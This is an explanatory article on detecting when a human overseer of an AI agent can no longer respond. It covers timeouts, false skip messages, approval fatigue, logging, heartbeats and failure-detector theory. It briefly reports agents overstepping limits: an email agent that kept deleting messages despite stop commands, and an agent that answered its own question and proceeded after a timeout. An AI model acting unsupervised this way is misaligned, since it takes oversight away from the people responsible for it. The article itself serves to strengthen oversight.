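# How an AI agent can tell that its human overseer is no longer able to respond

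## What a degraded feedback channel is and the mistakes a detector can make

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, taking actions such as running commands, editing files and sending messages. Developers commonly let an agent take harmless steps on its own and make it stop and ask a person before a risky one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends this kind of arrangement, in which people make decisions at defined points that depend on how risky and reversible the action is, because nobody can approve every step of a long task.

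The *overseer* is the person who gives those approvals and who can also correct the agent or order it to stop. This works only while the overseer can answer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, objects that the field judges approval rules as if the human reviewer were perfect and always available. Real reviewers sleep, lose phone signal and get tired. The problem is older than language models. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) describes Electric Elves, a system of software assistants that a research group at the University of Southern California used for over six months. Those assistants had to transfer control of a decision when a user did not respond.

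The *feedback channel* is everything between the agent's request and the overseer's reply: the software, the network, the notification, the person's attention and judgement, and the return path for the reply. A *degraded channel* no longer carries the overseer's considered judgement in time to matter. An answer may arrive too late, or arrive on time without reflecting that judgement.

The running example is a server-maintenance agent that looks after a company's machines around the clock and sends its approval requests to one on-call engineer. When she is available, her median response latency (the time from sending a request to receiving the reply) is 10 minutes, so half of her replies take longer. On 5% of requests she is absent, and no reply comes before the decision is due. These numbers are made up.

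### One request through the channel

At 02:00 a database server's disk is filling up. The agent estimates that the disk will be full at 04:00 and proposes to delete three weeks of old backups. Nobody can undo the deletion, so the agent needs the engineer's approval.

The request begins in the agent's own program, which has to write it, send it and wait. Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, a worked example from a company that makes software for long-running programs, shows a typical design. The program pauses at a risky action, runs a separate step that notifies someone, and waits for a decision, by default for five minutes. If the program crashes between writing the request and sending it, it may restart with an open request in its records that the engineer never received, in which case the agent gets no reply.

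Next, an application has to show her the request, and this step can fail. In the forum thread *Freezes on “Asking Questions” During Long Runs*, a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, reported a session that looked frozen. The reply explained that the agent had paused for an answer, and advised reloading the window if no question card was showing. When the card is missing, the agent again gets no reply, because nobody can see its question.

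The network connection can also fail. Sometimes this produces an error message, which makes the failure easy to detect, but often it produces nothing. Worse, it sometimes produces a false message, as another Cursor user reported in *AskQuestion tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*. The editor sent its agent a message that the user had skipped the questions when the user had not. The user ran eight trials over about 15 hours without submitting an answer, and all eight ended in the false message, after delays ranging from 18 minutes to more than three hours. In an earlier overnight case, the delay was about 44 seconds. Cursor's staff confirmed the bug. When an idle connection dropped, the program closed the pending question with an empty result, then turned that result into the exact sentence that reports a deliberate skip, so the agent could not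 tell the two apart. According to the staff, from version 3.10 the question stays open when the connection drops.

Even if the network is working, the engineer may miss a notification sent by email, chat or phone alarm because her phone is on mute. The agent may then have a record that the notification went out, but no reply. It would see the same thing if the phone rang and she slept through it, or if she were awake and reading the request carefully.

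She should then use her judgement and ask whether those backups are the only copies. If she taps "approve" without reading, all the machinery still works, and the agent receives a prompt, well-formed approval that reads the same as a considered one.

Last, the reply has to be matched to the right question. In the example from Temporal, each request carries an identifier, and the program disregards a decision whose identifier does not match the request it is waiting on. This is a sensible way to keep an old approval from being applied to a new question, but it also means that the agent receives nothing from a mismatched reply while the engineer believes she has answered. The Cursor thread *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior* describes a similar problem from the user's side. After a timeout, the question panel stayed open and looked usable, but answers submitted there had no effect.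 The agent had already gone ahead after receiving a message that the user had skipped the question.

So the agent has very little evidence. Whichever stage fails, it gets an occasional error message, a reply, or nothing.

### Four conditions

By 02:25 the maintenance agent has waited 25 minutes. There are three things that could be true of a channel in this state.

The engineer may be a *slow overseer*, who has not replied yet but will reply in time, or an *absent overseer*, who will not reply before the decision is due. There may also be a *link fault*, where she is available but a software or network failure is blocking the request or the reply. Someone could check for a link fault now, because it is a present condition. Slow and absent overseers are harder to tell apart because they differ in what happens later. If the agent has only silence to go on, its records at 02:25 are identical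 in both cases, and it can infer only that absence becomes more probable as the silence gets longer.

The fourth condition produces no silence at all. An *inattentive overseer* replies without examining what the agent asked.

Whether a given latency counts as degradation depends on the task's deadline. If the engineer answers at 02:40, she has taken 40 minutes, four times her median, but her reply is still useful because the disk will not be full until 04:00. If the disk were due to fill at 02:30, the same reply would be useless, and she would count as absent for that request even if she had been awake the whole time with her phone in her hand.

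Software timeouts tend to blur the difference between how long an agent will wait and when a decision is due. Agno's *Timeout*, a documentation page for an agent-building toolkit, presents the timeout as a deadline for the human response, with a policy that takes effect when it expires. But the developer chooses that limit, and it may have little to do with the real deadline. The sample agent in El Bruno's *What Happens When Nobody Approves the Agent?* (2026) allows five attempts of five seconds each, or 25 seconds in all, and treats continued silence as a denial. That suits a person sitting at the keyboard during a demonstration, but it would almost never suit an engineer whose median reply time is 10 minutes. Even the five-minute default in Temporal's example would expire before at least half of her replies.

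Neither silence nor a prompt reply proves whether the channel works. The false skip message in Cursor looked to the agent like a human response, but no human had responded. Inattentive replies are probably more common. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve repeated prompts stop paying attention to what they are approving. It adds that a tired overseer may approve quickly, and that a system which counts such approvals as successes can end up producing requests that are easy to approve without scrutiny.

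*Approval is not oversight* (2026), by the software company Unless, cites figures from Anthropic, the company behind the coding agent Claude Code: users approve 97% of permission prompts, and human review caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of poor oversight, since most requests may well deserve approval. The low catch rate is more worrying, because the approval step exists to stop dangerous commands. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) concludes that when approvals are a formality, the agent's real level of autonomy is higher than its configured level. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a high volume of requests can weaken scrutiny long before any particular failure gets through.

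### The two errors, and the delay

Here, a detector is software that uses the available evidence to report whether the channel is working or degraded. It can be wrong in two ways. A *false alarm* is a report that a working channel is degraded, and a *missed detection* is a report that a degraded channel is working. A detector can also be right but late. *Detection delay* is the time from the start of the degradation to the alarm.

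Detection delay starts when the channel degrades, which may be well before the agent sends a request. If the engineer fell into a deep sleep at 23:00 and the agent sent its first request of the night at 02:00, three hours of delay had passed before the agent could observe any silence.

A simple rule is to raise an alarm after a fixed period of silence. Applying it to 1,000 requests from the running example shows how the quantities trade off. The engineer is available for 950 of the requests and absent for 50.

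| Silence before the alarm | False alarms, out of 950 | Detection delay | Missed absences, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 475 or more | at least 2 minutes | those with a decision due within 2 minutes |
| 10 minutes | about 475 | at least 10 minutes | those with a decision due within 10 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 475 at most, probably far fewer | at least 60 minutes | those with a decision due within the hour |

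The figure is 475 because the median reply takes 10 minutes, so half of the 950 replies have not arrived by then. Waiting longer reduces false alarms but lengthens every detection delay, and an alarm that comes after the decision was due is too late to be useful. With the same evidence, a designer can only choose among the rows, while better evidence can improve several columns at once. None of the waiting times in the table helps detect an inattentive overseer, because that overseer still replies and each reply stops the timer.

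### What the errors cost

The harm a detector's mistake causes depends on what the agent does when the alarm goes off. For example, the agent might halt the risky work and call a second engineer.

A false alarm then costs stalled work and a needless interruption. The backups stay where they are while the first engineer is typing her answer, and a colleague has lost a night's sleep over nothing. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, keep these costs apart in a mathematical model of several agents that share one intermittently available person. Each period in which a task remains unfinished has a price, notifying the person has another, and the person's time to answer has a third. An agent that withdraws its question before anyone has answered still pays for the notification. In the model an agent can also carry on with work that does not depend on the answer, which makes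 waiting cheaper. (Wang and colleagues assume that every answer is correct, so the inattentive overseer does not appear in their model.)

Interrupting the overseer with repeated false alarms may also help make them inattentive. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) notes that the quality of review can fall when approval requests become too frequent or too hurried.

When a detector misses a degraded channel, the agent can end up acting without supervision. It may treat an approval that nobody thought about as permission to delete the backups. The same failure can occur when the agent doesn't wait for approval and relies on someone being able to stop it. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes how a researcher at Meta gave an agent access to her email, and it began to delete messages in bulk. She was present and alert, and she sent several stop commands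 from her phone, but they had no effect, and the deletions continued until she terminated the process by hand.

If the agent instead responds to the alarm by carrying on without the person, the consequences of the two mistakes are swapped, and a false alarm leads to unsupervised action. Claude Code worked this way for a time in 2026. If a user left one of its questions unanswered for 60 seconds, the program picked an answer and continued, so a user who was only slow to reply could set off a false alarm. The blog post *make claude code wait for your answer again* describes how this happened to one user three times in one session. The user looked back at the screen to find that the agent had already answered its own question and started work.

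Thariq, the developer on the Claude Code team who made the change, later explained that unanswered questions had been blocking long jobs. He wrote that he hadn't intended the question tool as a safety gate, but recognised that some users treated it as one. Anthropic had already made the timeout optional by then. According to Anthropic's current documentation, questions wait indefinitely by default, and users can choose a limit of 60 seconds, five minutes or ten minutes. Waiting indefinitely prevents this false alarm, but it also means the agent never notices an absence. One commenter in the same discussion had left a job that was meant to take hours and returned to find that the agent had asked a question near the start and done nothing since.

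So which error is worse depends on the case. If an agent stops when it raises an alarm, then the more harm an unsupervised action would do compared with an interruption, the less evidence the agent should need to raise one. If those three weeks of backups are the only copies, a fairly weak suspicion that the engineer's approvals have become automatic is enough to justify waking her colleague. The same suspicion probably isn't enough when the agent is restarting a web server that comes back up cleanly in a few seconds.

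## Giving the agent clocks, timestamps and unambiguous return messages

The language model inside the agent can't time a rule such as "raise an alarm after 60 minutes of silence", because it computes only while it is reading or producing text. When the maintenance agent sends its request at 02:00, the model finishes its output and stops. The *harness*, the ordinary program around the model, waits for a reply. If the engineer replies at 02:40, the harness runs the model again on the whole conversation, with her reply added at the end. Unless the harness adds a timestamp, the model receives the same text as it would if she had replied in four seconds.

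*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai et al., 2025) calls these two conditions the active state and the standby state. An active model could in principle estimate elapsed time from how much text it has produced, because it generates text at a fairly steady speed. A model on standby has only the message that ends the wait, and a message's length is a poor guide to how long the sender took. Someone may think for an hour and type one word, or paste a page in a second. Approvals are about the worst case, since so many are a single word or a tap on a button.

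The model also can't raise an alarm in the middle of a silence, because it isn't running at 02:25. The harness has to either raise the alarm itself or use a timer to start the model so that it can look at the situation.

### Models that have the time and do not use it

The obvious remedy is to put a timestamp on every message. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) tests how far this helps. The paper uses "temporal blindness" to mean an agent's failure to account for the real time that passes between messages. Its data set, TicToc, contains 1,864 conversations in which an agent looks something up and the user later asks a question that depends on the result. The conversations cover 76 scenarios, from tax rules that hardly change to stock prices that change within seconds. Each conversation has three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before the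 last question.

Human annotators judged whether the agent should look the information up again or answer from what it already had. The researchers kept the 3,016 samples with a clear human preference and gave 18 models the same choice. The score averages how often a model looked things up when people wanted it to and how often it refrained when they didn't, so guessing scores 50%.

The best model scored just above 55% without timestamps, and no model scored above 65% with them. Timestamps led most models to do more lookups, both needed and needless. The researchers then wrote the elapsed time beside the timestamp, as in "2 minutes passed", so that the models didn't have to calculate it. This made no difference for most models and added at most 4% for the rest.

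The models had timestamps but mostly didn't act on them. Cheng and colleagues searched the written reasoning of one family of models and found a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases. A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time did little. Detailed instructions with worked examples helped a few advanced reasoning models, and further training on human preferences produced large gains in smaller open models.

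TicToc tests decisions about using tools, not whether an agent can detect that its overseer has gone, so a score of 65% on it is not a detection rate. It is relevant to overseers only because it shows that a model can be given the elapsed time and still decide as if it didn't have it.

### Whether newer models do better

Models do better at reading clocks, but they still have no clock of their own. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked models from four families to estimate how long their own tasks would take. The estimates were four to seven times too long, and models predicted minutes for tasks that finished in seconds. Estimates made after the tasks were off by about a factor of ten in either direction, and errors in multi-step agent work were five- to tenfold.

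In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) put similar questions to three newer models, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. They took finished runs of 23 tasks and asked each agent how long its run had lasted. With a tool that reports elapsed time, the answers were almost exact. Without it they were still good (Sol was typically off by a factor of only 1.07), because the record of a run contains many clues, such as file dates and the durations of tool calls. When the researchers removed those clues, Sol's typical error rose to a factor of 5.4, and the errors of the other two models rose to about 2.6.

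An agent with access to a clock may still fail to follow it. In a separate experiment, the same researchers asked the three agents, all of which could check the time, to work for a set period. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, Sol in 39% and Fable in 4%.

Both papers concern the agent's own running time, which leaves clues in the transcript, while an engineer's silence does not. A model will therefore probably guess the length of an unrecorded silence less accurately than the length of a run with the clues removed, though neither paper measured this.

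*Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the overseer's case because it covers gaps in a conversation. In one scenario, a user books a medical check-up for 6 May, returns to the same conversation on 5 June and asks how to plan the evening. The earlier messages stay the same and only the clock changes. Across 940 responses, the five models tested reliably checked the date when the prompt omitted it. Some noted in their reasoning that the appointment had passed but still told the user to prepare for it.

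Putting the current date in the prompt made models less likely to treat a past appointment as upcoming. Giving them today's date, the appointment's date, and the fact that the appointment had passed eliminated this error. But many models then assumed that the appointment had taken place, though nothing in the record showed whether the user had gone. An agent waiting for approval could similarly know that the engineer has had an hour to respond and wrongly infer that the engineer has seen the request and has no objection.

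### Letting ordinary code keep the time

Elapsed time barely helped in TicToc, yet the date comparison eliminated an error in the later study. This is probably because Cheng and colleagues gave the models a duration and left them to decide whether it was long enough to matter, whereas Su and colleagues gave them the conclusion.

Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had pairs of GPT-5.1 agents bargain over a job offer under a time limit. When the agents learned the limit only at the start, they reached a deal in 4% of negotiations. When every message carried the time remaining, they reached a deal in 32%, though about two thirds of negotiations still failed. The agents nearly always succeeded when the limit was on the number of turns instead, so they knew how to negotiate.

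For a detector, then, ordinary code should do the subtraction and also the comparison with the deadline. At 02:25 the harness computes

elapsed time = 02:25 − 02:00 = 25 minutes

time left = 04:00 − 02:25 = 95 minutes

and passes the model a statement such as: "The request has been open for 25 minutes. The decision is due in 95 minutes. Nobody has approved the deletion." The last sentence guards against the slip from silence to consent. Better still, the harness should block the deletion until an approval arrives, so that nothing depends on how the model reads the statement.

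*ChronoState* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026) also recommends plain code for simple checks, such as whether a deadline has passed, even though it describes a small model trained to take elapsed time as a number fed directly into its internal computation. The model chose the right action in 93% of cases when given the correct time and in 55% when given no time. When the researchers swapped the times between examples, accuracy fell to 33%, so a wrong clock was worse for this model than no clock.

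The harness should measure durations with a *monotonic clock*, a counter that only moves forward, because an ordinary clock can jump. Suppose that on the autumn night when British clocks go back, the agent sends a request at 01:50 and the engineer answers 20 minutes later. The local time of her answer is 01:10, so subtraction gives a response latency of minus 40 minutes. Monotonic clocks usually start again when the machine restarts, so a log that has to survive a crash should also record the date and time in UTC, which has no daylight saving.

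### The skip that nobody pressed

An accurate clock doesn't help the agent if the message it timestamps is false. The clearest public example is the Cursor thread *AskQuestion tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*, where the false skip message described earlier read "Questions skipped by the user, continue with the information you already have".

The user who reported this in 2026 tried four kinds of question, twice each, and left them all unanswered. These were the delays before the false message:

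| Type of question | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Four questions, one choice each | 2 h 35 min 29 s | 1 h 39 min 9 s |
| Two questions, one choice each | 18 min 28 s | 2 h 19 min 49 s |
| One long question | 20 min 30 s | 2 h 19 min 6 s |
| Four questions, several choices each | 3 h 17 min 24 s | 2 h 3 min 24 s |

The same pair of questions lasted over seven times longer in the second run than in the first, so neither the form of the question nor a fixed timer explained the delay. The user also ruled out a sleeping computer, because two of the false skips arrived while the user was working on the machine. In the earlier overnight case, the message came after about 44 seconds. A real person could plausibly glance at four questions and skip them in that time, so a detector can't filter out false skips by their timing.

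The most troubling incident happened while the overseer was present and paying attention. The user reported that she was filling in the answers, with the question window active, when the agent received a false skip, a message reporting that she had declined to answer. The agent never received the text she had typed but not submitted.

This account comes from the user, who also suspected a cause on Cursor's servers, perhaps a routine clean-up of old questions or a restart. Cursor's staff confirmed the bug but traced it to the dropped idle connections described earlier. They said that Cursor's other approval windows, such as the one for terminal commands, include code that responds when the connection breaks, but the question window lacked it, and that this explanation fitted the widely varying delays. They called the skip during typing the worst case but described no tests of their own, so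 the delays and the typing incident rest on the user's report.

A timeout may have been a second cause. In *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, the staff told another user that questions used to be skipped automatically after a timeout, but not in recent versions. The user tested version 3.7.40 in three ways: leaving the questions untouched, half-typing an answer, and selecting an option without submitting it. The agent received the skip message every time. The staff agreed that this shouldn't happen and asked engineers to find out why the timer was still firing. The same message could therefore mean that a person had skipped the question, that a timer had run out or that a connection had dropped.

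The first user had asked for a separate message for timeouts. The staff wrote that instead of adding one, they had made version 3.10 keep the question open, so that it could no longer be skipped without the user. They asked people in the thread to check this but said nobody needed to reply if everything worked, so a lack of replies can't confirm the fix.

If this works as described, the agent should no longer receive false evidence that someone is there. But a question still awaiting an answer gives it no evidence that the overseer is absent.

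Before the fix, the first user had worked around the problem by writing a rule that required the agent to note the time before and after each question, ignore any skip message, ask again in an ordinary message and then stop. The user said it had worked so far. However, a person who really does skip a question gets it a second time. The rule also works only if the model obeys it, whereas a separate code from the harness would have removed the ambiguity.

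### What the log should contain

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) gives general rules for avoiding this kind of confusion, based on building one harness and testing ten others. Every turn of work should end with exactly one recorded reason, and every action the model requests should have exactly one result, matched to it by an identifier. Joshi's own harness distinguishes 21 outcomes. One listed failure is an error that the program handles quietly and stores as "completed", so the history looks healthy.

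Joshi checked that harness against a 30-item list, and it failed 14. In one case the harness stored a reply as complete although the connection had closed without the usual end signal. This is one developer's check of their own work, so it can't show how common such faults are, but it suggests that they can remain even in a program whose author is looking for them.

For detecting a degraded channel, the harness needs one log entry per request. Here is an entry for a night when everything works:

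| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Request identifier | 4127 | Matches the reply to the question |
| Decision due | 04:00:00 | Gives the time left |
| Sent | 02:00:00 | Starts the count of elapsed time |
| Delivered | 02:00:03 | Shows that the request reached her phone |
| Opened | 02:11:20 | Starts the decision time |
| Answered | 02:12:05 | Ends both counts |
| Who answered | On-call engineer, signed in on her phone | Shows whose presence the reply is evidence of |
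| Return code | Answered | Shows how the request ended |

Her response latency, from sent to answered, is 12 minutes 5 seconds. Her *decision time*, from opening the request to answering it, is 45 seconds. A log with only the first and last times would omit her decision time, which is the main clue to whether she read the request. The harness should use the same clock to record the opening and the answer. If the phone records the opening and the server records the answer, a phone that is a minute fast would make her decision time negative.

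The harness should also fill in "who answered" from the sign-in, never from the text of the reply. In Joshi's harness, messages typed by a person are marked as such, and a turn counts as watched only if it has that mark. The name also matters because if a colleague answers for the engineer, the company has its decision, but the reply gives the detector no evidence about whether she is awake.

The return code needs at least five values:

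| Code | What happened | What it shows about the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | She approved, rejected or corrected the proposal | She was there at that time |
| Declined | She chose not to decide | She was there at that time |
| Timed out | The wait set by the developer ran out | She is slow or absent, or a fault went unnoticed |
| Undeliverable | The messaging service could not deliver the request | Nothing |
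| Connection lost | The link broke while the request was open | Nothing, and she may even have answered |

A rejection should be recorded as "answered", since "don't delete those backups" is a considered judgement. Only a person's action should produce either of the first two codes. If a timer picks an answer on the user's behalf, as Claude Code's 60-second timer did, the log should still show "timed out", whatever the agent does next.

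Designs for agents that wait on other agents contain a similar safeguard. In *AutoSwarm* (2026), a system for coordinating groups of agents, an expired wait leaves the question unresolved, and the agent can't treat the missing result as accepted. The same rule makes sense when an agent waits for a human overseer, because a timeout only means that the program has stopped waiting.

"Connection lost" needs particular care, because it describes only the harness's end of the connection. *Nexus* (2026), which describes software for running agents across several devices, notes that cancelling a wait on one machine doesn't show that the action on the other has stopped. The request may still be on the engineer's phone, and she may approve it at 02:40. The harness should log that late approval as a new event under the same identifier, without overwriting the earlier code, and tell her whether the approval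 still counts.

### How merging two codes hides a failure

Suppose the maintenance agent's harness also returns "declined" when a connection is lost, as Cursor's did in effect. The detector raises an alarm when a request has gone 60 minutes without a reply.

The agent sends its request at 02:00. At 02:18 the connection drops, before the engineer has opened the request, and the harness writes "declined". The detector records this as a human reply with a latency of 18 minutes, which is ordinary for someone whose median is 10 minutes. It stops the timer and reports a working channel. The agent takes the refusal as the engineer's decision and leaves the backups alone. At 04:00 the disk fills up and the database stops. If someone repairs the connection at 06:00, the detector will have been wrong for 3 hours and 42 minutes without coming close to raising an alarm.

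With a separate code for lost connections, the detector could have reported a link fault at 02:18, leaving 102 minutes to reach the engineer another way. Even a harness that returned nothing would have done better than the merged code, because the silence would have continued and triggered the 60-minute rule at 03:00, with an hour left.

The false 18-minute reply also enters the record of how quickly the engineer responds, so it will affect any threshold later calculated from that record. In the running example, she is absent for 50 of 1,000 requests. If the harness logged all 50 as "declined", the record would show 1,000 human replies and no absences. Nobody could correct the record, because the harness did not log which replies came from a person.

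## Heartbeats and delivery receipts

Engineers who build systems out of many computers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. When a message from one machine fails to reach another on time, the receiving machine's software has to treat the sender as either crashed or slow. The usual tool is the *heartbeat*, a signal that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running.

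The maintenance agent can use a heartbeat too. A small program on the engineer's laptop could send the harness a message about once a minute, whether or not a request is open. If the laptop goes offline at 23:00, the harness can then detect this within minutes, instead of having no sign of it until its first request at 02:00.

### Crashed or slow

*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) studies *asynchronous* systems, in which there is no limit on how long a message takes or how slowly a program runs. The programs also have no synchronised clocks and can't use timeouts, so one program can't tell whether another has stopped or is running very slowly.

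A timeout can't reliably distinguish a crash from a slow network if message delays have no limit. Suppose the detector reports a crash once time T has passed since the last heartbeat. One night, the laptop's battery dies at 23:00. Another night, the laptop is fine, but the network delays its messages until just after the timeout. When the timeout expires, the detector has the same evidence on both nights, so it reports a crash on both and is wrong on the second. A larger T doesn't fix this, because the network may delay the messages even longer. A detector that never reports a crash avoids this mistake but misses the dead battery.

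Fischer and colleagues took this as a premise in their theorem about *consensus*, the task of getting several programs to agree on one value. They proved that no protocol can guarantee consensus in an asynchronous system if even one program may stop without notice. The proof starts from a state in which the programs could still agree on either value, and shows that some order of messages always leads to another such state, so the programs can go on forever without deciding. Fischer and colleagues added that such problems may still be solvable in practice if designers make realistic assumptions about timing or ask for less than a guarantee.

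The designer knows more about an on-call engineer, including how quickly she usually replies. By the 04:00 deadline it is clear whether she was slow or absent, but that is too late to help. Any earlier judgment depends on an assumption about how long delays usually last, and will sometimes be wrong.

### Completeness and accuracy

Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), accepted that detectors make mistakes and asked which mistakes a system can tolerate. In their model, each machine keeps a list of the programs it currently suspects of having crashed. The machine may add a working program by mistake and remove it later.

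*Completeness* rules out missed detections by requiring the detector to eventually suspect every program that crashes, and to keep suspecting it. *Accuracy* limits false alarms, in which the detector suspects a program that is still working. The strictest version of accuracy allows no false alarms, while a looser one requires only that they eventually stop.

Neither completeness nor accuracy is very useful alone. Chandra and Toueg point out that a detector that always suspects everyone is perfectly complete but gives its users no information. A detector that never suspects anyone is just as useless, even though it is perfectly accurate.

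They also outline a simple design in which each program regularly sends an "alive" message. If the message is late, the detector adds the program to its list. If the message then arrives, the detector removes the program and lengthens the timeout to make the same mistake less likely.

Applying this model to a human overseer takes some care. In the model, a crashed program never recovers, but an engineer who falls asleep at 23:00 may be awake again at 03:00, so the detector must also notice when she comes back. The properties guarantee only that something happens "eventually", which could be after the disk is full. A timeout that only grows can also become too long to be useful. If it starts at 90 seconds and doubles after each false alarm, it reaches 96 minutes after six.

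Chandra and Toueg designed their algorithms so that the most a faulty detector can do is prevent a decision, not cause a wrong one. The maintenance agent has the same protection if its harness blocks the deletion until an approval arrives.

### Measuring a detector

*On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors* (Chen, Toueg and Aguilera, 2000) replaced "eventually" with numbers for how fast a detector finds real failures and how well it avoids false alarms. Dobre, Pop and colleagues define the six measures below in *Robust Failure Detection Architecture for Large Scale Distributed Systems* (2009), but credit them to Chandra and Toueg. The example is a day when the laptop works throughout and the detector raises four evenly spaced false alarms, each lasting three minutes.

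| Measure | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection time | From a crash to the start of lasting suspicion | None, since nothing crashed |
| Mistake recurrence time | From one false alarm to the next | 6 hours |
| Mistake duration | How long a false alarm lasts | 3 minutes |
| Mistake rate | False alarms per unit of time | 4 a day |
| Good period | Time without suspicion between false alarms | 5 hours 57 minutes |
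| Query accuracy | Chance that the report is right at a random moment | 357 ÷ 360 = 99.2% |

Detection time is the same quantity as detection delay. The last row divides the good period by the recurrence time, both in minutes.

A second detector that raises one false alarm that day, lasting 12 minutes, also has a query accuracy of 99.2%, but its mistake rate is a quarter as high. The second detector is much better if every alarm wakes a colleague, but the two are equally good if the harness only checks the detector when it is about to send a request. *Which ◇P Algorithm is Suitable for You?* (Wang, Schiller and Chiasserini, 2026) repeats advice from Chen's team that the mistake rate matters most when each mistake triggers a serious interruption, and query accuracy matters most when a program consults the detector at random times.

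Chen's team also designed a detector that uses recent heartbeats to predict when the next one will arrive, adds a fixed safety margin, and reports a suspected failure if nothing has come by then. If a heartbeat is expected at 02:01:00 and the margin is 30 seconds, the alarm goes off at 02:01:30. In the 2002 journal version, they showed that this design is optimal among a large class of detectors on some of their measures.

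### The accrual detector, step by step

An *accrual detector* gives a number that rises as the silence grows, rather than the yes or no of a timeout, and each user can choose a threshold. The maintenance agent could postpone a risky step when the number passes a low threshold and call a second engineer when it passes a higher one.

The detector first records the intervals between recent heartbeats. Suppose the last five were 46, 62, 60, 58 and 74 seconds. (A real detector would use far more. Most of those that Wang and colleagues tested with a record of past arrivals kept the latest 1,000.)

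Next it fits a distribution. The mean of these five intervals is 60 seconds and the standard deviation is 10 seconds. The harness doesn't even need to keep the list. Seeger, Bröring and Carle (2019), in *Optimally Self-Healing IoT Choreographies*, store only the number of intervals, their sum and the sum of their squares, which here are 5, 300 and 18,400. The variance is then

(18,400 − 5 × 60²) ÷ 4 = 100

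and its square root is 10.

Finally, the detector takes the time t since the last heartbeat and computes

φ(t) = −log₁₀ P(the next heartbeat arrives later than t)

Each extra point of φ means that such a long silence is ten times less likely if the laptop is still running. Eighty seconds is two standard deviations above the mean, so if the intervals follow a normal distribution, a longer gap has a probability of about 0.023 and φ is about 1.6.

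| Time since last heartbeat | Probability of a longer gap | φ | False alarms with the threshold here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 s | 0.023 | 1.6 | About 33 a day |
| 90 s | 0.0013 | 2.9 | About 2 a day |
| 100 s | 0.00003 | 4.5 | About 1 every 22 days |

The last column is the probability multiplied by the 1,440 heartbeats in a day. Waiting twenty seconds longer removes nearly all the false alarms, if the normal distribution fits.

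A normal distribution often fits the gaps between heartbeats poorly. If the network loses a single heartbeat, the gap will be about 120 seconds and φ will reach 9.0. Under the normal fit, that is a one-in-a-billion event, but networks routinely lose messages. Dobre and colleagues note that losses also tend to come in bursts, which makes detectors of this kind vulnerable.

Seeger and colleagues avoid the normal assumption by using Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how likely a long gap can be for any distribution with the same mean and standard deviation:

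P(gap longer than t) ≤ σ² ÷ (σ² + (t − μ)²), for t above the mean

Here μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. At 80 seconds the limit is 100 ÷ 500 = 0.2, so φ is only 0.7. An alarm set at φ = 3 would go off after 91 seconds under the normal fit and after 376 seconds under Chebyshev's inequality. Chebyshev's inequality assumes less about the shape of the distribution, and the resulting extra wait of about five minutes is short for an overseer with a two-hour deadline.

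The choice of data can matter even more. Suppose the laptop is shut for eight hours overnight, and the harness records this as one interval of 28,800 seconds among 999 ordinary ones. The mean rises to about 89 seconds and the standard deviation to about 909. Under the normal fit, φ then takes 48 minutes instead of 91 seconds to reach 3. The delay lasts until the long interval drops out of the record, nearly 17 hours later. The harness should therefore leave out known outages when it fits the distribution.

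φ measures how unusual the silence would be if the laptop were still running. Seeger and colleagues describe it as expressing the probability that a machine has crashed, but the formula doesn't account for how often machines crash. A φ of 3 therefore doesn't mean that the laptop is 99.9% likely to be down, and it is even weaker evidence that the engineer can't respond.

### Thirteen detectors on recorded traffic

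Before 2026, researchers had mostly used their own data to compare each new detector with a few others. Wang and colleagues built 13 detectors and tested them on four machines in PlanetLab, a shared research network. Two were in Sweden, one in Poland and one in Belgium. In the basic arrangement, one machine monitored the other three, which sent heartbeats 10 or 100 times a second.

The researchers recorded 24 hours of traffic for each setting and replayed the same recordings to ten of the detectors. The other three ran live for about two hours per configuration because they send their own queries or share findings with each other, which a recording can't reproduce. To simulate a crash in a recording, the researchers hid a machine's messages for 30 seconds.

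No detector was best throughout. A detector called 2W had the fewest errors in 12 of 16 combinations of setting and error measure when detection could take up to half a second, and in 10 of 16 when it could take up to two seconds. 2W makes one prediction from a long history and another from the latest heartbeat, so it can respond to a sudden change while still taking the longer record into account. When detection had to take less than a fifth of a second, the best detector depended on the setting and often on the error measure.

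At 100 heartbeats a second under moderate load, relaxing the limit on detection time from 50 milliseconds to two seconds cut the lowest achievable mistake rate about 130-fold. More frequent heartbeats helped only when detection had to be very fast. In recordings without simulated crashes, sending 100 heartbeats a second instead of 10 cut the mistake rate by 99% when the limit was 100 milliseconds. When the limit was 500 milliseconds, the slower rate produced 22% fewer mistakes. An agent that can wait several minutes probably gains little from a heartbeat every second.

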